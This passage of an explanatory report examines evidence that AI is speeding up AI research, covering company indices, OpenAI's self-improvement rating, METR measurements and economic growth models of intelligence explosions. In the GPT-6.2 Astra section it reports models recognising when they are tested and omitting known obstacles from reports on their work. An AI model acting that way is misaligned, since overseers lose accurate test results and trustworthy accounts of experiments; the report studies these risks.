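where a is the importance of code. If a is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. The result depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that the code is no wordier. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold and output would rise only 1.6 times. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. Even a researcher who produces twice as much may not double the pace of progress, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

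Anthropic tests programming skill more directly by giving a model working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asking it to make the code run faster. Anthropic counts a fourfold speed-up as four to eight hours of work for a person. In November 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of that model, reported an average speed-up of about 16.5-fold. But the result depends heavily on how slow the code was at the start. Experts have already spent years tuning the code that trains leading models, and AlphaEvolve's improvements to such code at Google cut training time by 1 percent.

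### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's research and development Claude "leads". The estimate was 26 percent for August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to the Los Angeles Times, to lead a task Claude must be able to complete most of it from start to finish after a high-level prompt, with people still supervising.

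This index bears more directly on the autonomous claim than the share of code does, because it covers whole tasks. But a person still writes the prompt, and that can be the hardest part. Even a high-level prompt such as "Find out why training became unstable on Tuesday" already includes a decision about what is worth investigating. Anthropic's own models also made the ratings. If they tend to overrate Claude's work, the index is too high. A new model that rates differently could also change the index even if the research did not change.

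The index also does not measure speed. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, since someone has to supervise Claude.

### OpenAI's research intern

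OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached a goal it set a year earlier, an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

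OpenAI supported the announcement with data on how its researchers use agents. Its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June agents had still logged less work than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

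These figures measure effort, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day spent on a good one. Among researchers who run experiments, the average number per person also reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that researchers had gained more computing power over the same period, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the agents.

More than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. Counting failed tasks as well, agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length on their own. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Use grew across the phases between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare.

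OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Supervising a run that people designed is different from designing one. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October report for the research institute RAND, reviewed the public evidence and found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A company could have an undisclosed system that does, although OpenAI's data on planning and Anthropic's definition of "lead" make that less likely.

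### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published a system card that rated a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses such ratings to decide what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines two levels for self-improvement.

- **High.** The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how that researcher worked in 2024.
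- **Critical.** The model can do AI research and development entirely by itself. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or by a jump as large as the one from its model o1 to its successor o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

A model at the High level satisfies a strong form of the weak claim. The Critical level is close to the autonomous claim. Its second test, progress five times as fast for months, also covers some of the compounding claim, but not all of it, because a steady fivefold pace could come from a single large gain that does not lead to others.

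In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. The November card calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first *externally released* model to do so, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with Astra, did not reach High. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the card's descriptions of the five tests.

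| Test | What the model has to do | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed | The code and logs of the failed experiment |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program, called a kernel, that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip | A reference program whose output it must match |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch | The level of prediction accuracy to reach |
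| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already-trained model at a set task by training it further | The task, and a limit on time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a model for a machine-learning competition | The data, and reference solutions to rank it against |

OpenAI classes the first two as tests for an initial stage and the other three as tests for a second stage. The debugging test most resembles everyday research, because it uses OpenAI's own failures and the cause may be anywhere in the code. The kernel test resembles what AlphaEvolve did for Google's chips, and NanoGPT resembles the public speedrun in which agents have already beaten people. Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from barely useful to very useful at a task. He also notes an unexplained drop in some other scores.

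In every test, someone has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as solving it, so none of the tests measures the ability to set direction or the open-ended judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. The tests also involve small models or single components, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small trials can be a poor guide to what works at large scale.

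OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, but the tests measure what the model does alone on set tasks. A kernel test score can't be converted directly into the amount of help a mid-career engineer would give, so the rating also depends on OpenAI's judgement of how its staff use the model. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with the staff's experience with the model. He also points out that Astra scored barely higher than Sol on OpenAI's own index of general capability, even though the two fell on different sides of the High threshold.

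Other findings in the card bear on whether such a model could run a loop without people. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its test results may be a worse guide to how it works in practice. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a research agent leaves out that half its runs crashed, the next round may build on a result that does not hold. OpenAI warns of this kind of corrupted research because a false account of an experiment could survive review and influence later models.

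The lower running costs may matter as much for research as any of the test scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work at a computer terminal, at less than a third of the cost. A laboratory could run about three times as many agents for the same money, if it has enough computers for their experiments.

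### How long a task an agent can finish

Research projects take much longer than most tests, so it matters how performance changes as tasks get longer. METR measures this with a *time horizon*. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

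chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, and a model may finish them in minutes. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, so the curve predicts 90 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 7 minutes. An agent that fails half its five-hour tasks can still be useful if someone checks the results, but not in a long unsupervised project.

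According to *Featured Research*, METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, and it found broadly similar rates in nine other benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks, it estimated that horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. This growth is good evidence that agents can sustain increasingly long pieces of well-defined work.

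The measurements become unreliable for long tasks, where they would be most informative about research. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a set, the results give little indication of where it would begin to fail. Sixteen hours is two working days, while the researchers whose questions Kirgis and colleagues borrowed had worked on them for months. Longer tasks are expensive to make because skilled people have to do them first, and many research projects could not be scored automatically.

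### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

The most thorough study of a company's own data came out on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for about 11 weeks, including the scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

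METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

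Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as without AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also concluded that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

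METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a good deal of uncertainty, so a doubled pace would not mean that AI alone had doubled it. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and other causes account for a fifth of the rise, those causes alone would have raised it to 1.18, and AI multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. METR's central estimates therefore do not establish a doubling due to AI, although the top of its range would allow one, and METR considered its interviews and surveys consistent with one.

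METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but other explanations are harder to exclude. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found that progress across the field had sped up on three of four measures, and it attributed this to reasoning models. People invented these models, and a company that adopted them would improve faster even if its staff never used an agent. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also warned that growth may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison, which would make later growth look faster. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with OpenAI.

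The trend also depends on which models are included. A line Anthropic fitted to eight of its earlier models rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, but Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only 1 point above it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, so the case for continuing acceleration relies on models that outsiders cannot test.

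The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones agents learn fastest. If agents improved at these tasks but not at choosing research directions, the index would rise and overstate progress towards a system that can do research by itself. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

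It also found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion.

### Why staff estimates are so much higher

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

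People are also bad at estimating the effect. In METR's controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even that estimate.

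Anthropic had relied on a staff survey earlier, in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, the survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the answers. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

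### What outsiders can check

METR had more access than any earlier outside reviewer has described, but readers can check little of its findings. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only say that it had relied on evidence it could not show. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

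That is a plausible reason, but it applies to nearly all the evidence that would settle the matter. A convincing case that AI sped up training would have to describe which changes helped and who or what thought of them, and those are a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic also had conflicting incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could attract investors. But it had called for the industry to slow down, and a high figure could bring regulation or require stricter safeguards under its own policy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read the study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

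Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading developers on how much of their research AI carries out, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement began with an AI's idea. These figures would be useful, and publishing them would reveal much less than publishing a training recipe. The third would be the hardest to produce, because after a person and an AI agent have worked on a problem together for a week, it may be unclear which of them an idea came from.

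## Growth models and expert judgement on whether gains compound

Whether gains compound depends on the feedback strength, which nobody has measured directly at a leading laboratory. Even complete figures from every developer would mainly show how much AI contributes to research now. Researchers therefore estimate the feedback strength with growth models, mostly from economics.

### Feedback strength in a simple example

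Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's capability, and each later round adds f times as much as the one before.

| f | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.4 | 32 | 33 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 52 | 260 | 1,867 |

With f = 0.7, the total can never pass 10 / (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points. With f = 1, it grows steadily. The system improves itself in both cases, but its gains compound only when f is greater than 1.

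Values of f close to 1 are hard to tell apart early on. After five rounds, f = 0.95 gives 45 points and f = 1.05 gives 55, a difference that a noisy benchmark might not detect. After fifty rounds, the totals are 185 and about 2,100.

Feedback strength rises when AI takes over more of the research, when better models cost less to run, or when a good evaluator lets the loop adopt changes without waiting for people. It falls when the easy improvements run out, when agents duplicate each other's work, or when research must wait for something AI does not supply, such as more computers or a person's decision. These conditions change as the system improves, so f can start above 1 and later drop below it.

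In the models below, a point usually stands for a fixed percentage improvement, so f = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth and a higher f means the growth rate keeps rising. Below the threshold, progress in these models slows but, unlike in the example, need not reach a ceiling.

### How much harder good ideas are to find

Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find. If each improvement takes more research than the last, a machine that is better at research might only keep pace. Computer chips are the best-known example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

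The economist Charles Jones put this effect into a growth equation in 1995, and most models of self-improvement start from it:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software.
- L is the amount of research effort.
- λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find.
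- δ sets the overall scale.

If L stays fixed, growth slows as A rises for any β above zero. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*. On a steady growth path, it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

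This ratio weakens Thorstad's objection when applied to chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The return was therefore about 5, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Chips were not doing the research, so that return could not feed back into more research effort. Still, rising difficulty stops a self-improvement loop only if it rises faster than the loop can add researchers.

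For AI software, the return seems to be much closer to 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it is high enough for fully automated research to overcome diminishing returns. They say the first systems able to do all of AI development might then produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, later estimated the return at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That range includes both a loop that dies out and one that accelerates strongly. The estimate is not the good evidence of sustained acceleration that Thorstad demands, but it does not show that rising difficulty would prevent it either.

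### Multiplying the steps of today's loop

AI does not yet do all the research, so the current strength of the loop is a separate question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. It measures each step by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If a 1 percent gain in algorithms produces 2 percent more capability, and each 1 percent of capability adds 0.4 percent to research effort, then research effort rises by 0.8 percent. The strength of the full loop also depends on how much that extra effort improves algorithms.

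Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This makes the third number 6.5 on their scale. The middle number, for which they found almost no direct evidence, would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would then have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

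To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain, which the economists think is probably too high. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is 9 percent a point, so they conclude that the feedback appears to be getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

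This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the gain was spread evenly across the points. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 19 percent, which is over the threshold. If the gain over those last eight points was only twofold, the figure falls back to 9 percent.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process is rising tenfold a year, not threefold. With the other inputs unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so even 9 percent would be enough. The threshold could just as easily be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster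 than threefold a year but algorithmic efficiency is not, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

A loop that passes the threshold may also stay above it only for a time. If AI can speed up only half of training work, Amdahl's formula limits the total speed-up to twofold, however good the AI gets at its half. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in abilities of broad economic value.

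Their main calculation holds computing power fixed. When they let income from AI pay for more chips and data, gains in AI can also lead to further gains through that spending. This feedback is slower, because building chips and data centres takes time, but it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Many growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of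 compute.

Acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI can do far more of the tasks it already handles, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do half of the tasks and its labour were unlimited, total research output would rise about sixfold and then stop rising. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more tasks, with less for each.

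The condition is that the smaller of two returns must exceed 1:

efficiency return = λη / β  
capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation. When technology advances by 1 percent, work per unit of compute rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The last quantity, σ, measures how easily an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

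His capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases it on METR's time horizons and assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow a certain statistical pattern. The efficiency return is the 1.07 mentioned above, so efficiency is probably the constraint. When he drew values at random from the uncertain ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced a software-driven explosion. That percentage assumes the model's structure is correct, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen.

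Tadepalli found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Time horizons get far more public attention, but they relate to the return that is less likely to be the obstacle.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

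Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out the compute they need for experiments, which might hold them back first. To find out whether it would, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula for combining two inputs:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. Tadepalli's σ has the same meaning but applies to different research tasks instead of labour and compute. When σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result.

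If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, and compute then stays fixed, research output grows as follows:

| Increase in research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times | No change |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times | No change |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 1.998 times | No change |

If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would less than double output. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion would happen only if human researchers working alone could also produce one, which they consider fairly implausible.

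They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Their first specification gave 2.58, which implies that labour replaces compute easily. The second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that labour hardly replaces compute at all.

The two results differ because the specifications use different inputs. The first uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies used far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. The second uses the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models were growing, so the price of each such experiment rose faster than pay. The companies continued to run these experiments, which suggests that they could not replace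 them with researchers' time.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much research and development compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two figures may use different definitions. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over the decade could.

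Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, quotes researchers at Epoch AI who knew of no good estimate for AI research. They pointed out that inputs in other parts of the economy often limit each other in this way. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute and long training runs would slow progress, but think there are plausible ways around both.

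One possible way is to run smaller experiments. If trials at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same resources. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this one-time benefit does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small trials. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests this is difficult, because some of the most valuable innovations looked unimpressive at small scale.

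Substitution might also get harder as research labour becomes abundant. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill noted that if σ started above 1 and fell below it, an explosion could begin and then fizzle. Early data would then give the wrong impression of how the process ends.

### A threshold that does not depend on intelligence

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the whole research organisation, including its people, with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

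R = χa / σ

- a is the amount by which a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review, training and release.
- σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and has nothing to do with substitution here.

Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1. Suppose one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 30 percent, two thirds of that benefit survives, and rising difficulty takes away 25 percent. Then R is 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8. If better testing and faster review allow 90 percent of the benefit to survive, R rises to 1.08 without the model becoming more intelligent.

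Gains can also compound across several laboratories even if they would not compound within any one of them. If each of two laboratories gets back 0.8 from its own improvements and 0.3 from the other's, through published research or shared tools, the combined figure is 1.1.

Burtsev had no measurements for a, χ or σ, so he chose values to show what different strengths of feedback would do. Every scenario below starts in 2026, with a half-year delay before an improvement affects research.

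| Potential gain, a | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, so fast progress is poor evidence that gains compound. In the last three rows, R rises above 1 for a while, then falls again as the remaining improvements get harder.

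The dates deserve little weight. Burtsev set the no-feedback case to reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. But experts who expect AI to speed up AI research have presumably already allowed for this in their estimates, so adding feedback may count the speedup twice.

Delay also limits how fast gains can compound. However much research a company does, a small gain can grow at most about R-fold per cycle. If R is 1.5 and there are two cycles a year, the gain can grow at most about 2.25-fold (1.5 × 1.5) a year.

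### Generation time and growth to infinity

Some growth models predict that capability would become infinite by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The simplest such model is

rate of improvement = k × A^r

where k is a constant and r is above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord examined what this prediction assumes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that in such an equation every tiny gain feeds back immediately. A real loop takes time to go round, because someone or something has to build and test the next system first.

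The result also depends on how long each round takes. In the earlier example, if f is 1.2 and each round takes a year, the gains grow every year, but the total is still finite after any number of years. If f is 1, every round adds only 10 points. But if each round is also 10 percent shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 years, and the total passes every finite number within that time. If f is 0.7 and the rounds shrink at the same rate, the total still levels off at about 33.

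Ord proves the general rule. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is its gain, a singularity occurs if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. They never produce a singularity, however large the gain in each round.

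Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink that far. The fastest loops, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, change only a small part of the system. They would probably run out of improvements if the slower parts, such as pretraining and chips, stayed the same. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human work, settle into faster exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and then level off.

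His result refutes the literal prediction of infinity, but not the claim that gains compound, which requires only sustained acceleration. It also doesn't show that progress would be slow or safe. Even if AI only ran the same research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

The result also limits what a measurement like that of Cunningham and colleagues can establish, because a loop above the threshold today may not stay there, and one below it may speed up later. Ord recommends that policymakers consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds are getting shorter and how close they are to a minimum.

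Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A METR time horizon could even become infinite without infinite intelligence, since an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

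### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 AI researchers to discuss the same loop for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could hold it back, whether companies would release such systems, and what to do about the risks.

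Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers named compute as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

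The sharpest split was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, and academics, who more often expected it to need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and could see unreleased work. But companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have investors to impress. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

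Field and colleagues did not choose a random sample and do not claim to have found a consensus. They also defined an intelligence explosion differently from the growth models, describing it to participants as exponential growth that eventually no longer needs people. In the models, exponential growth is only the borderline case, and whether people remain involved is a separate question. Someone could accept the definition given to participants without believing that the growth rate would keep rising.

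In 2022, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked about the argument more directly. It asked respondents to suppose that AI did nearly all research and development, and to estimate the chance that the resulting feedback would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was about an even chance, and 54 percent of respondents rated it at least that likely. Because respondents were asked to assume automation, the survey measured their views on whether gains would compound, not on when or whether AI will do the research by itself.

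In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

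Expert opinion cannot establish that self-evolving AI is possible. Researchers have never seen a self-improvement loop run for many rounds without people, so they cannot judge from experience how one would behave. Widespread agreement that self-evolving AI is possible is still some evidence that the idea does not rest on an obvious mistake. Experts can also point to obstacles that a simple model leaves out.

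Experts could contribute more by answering questions about what they have observed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. A manager who expected little from doubling researchers alone, but much more from doubling both, would be describing a laboratory where compute limits what researchers can do. Answers from several companies would help to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications without requiring anyone to predict an intelligence explosion.
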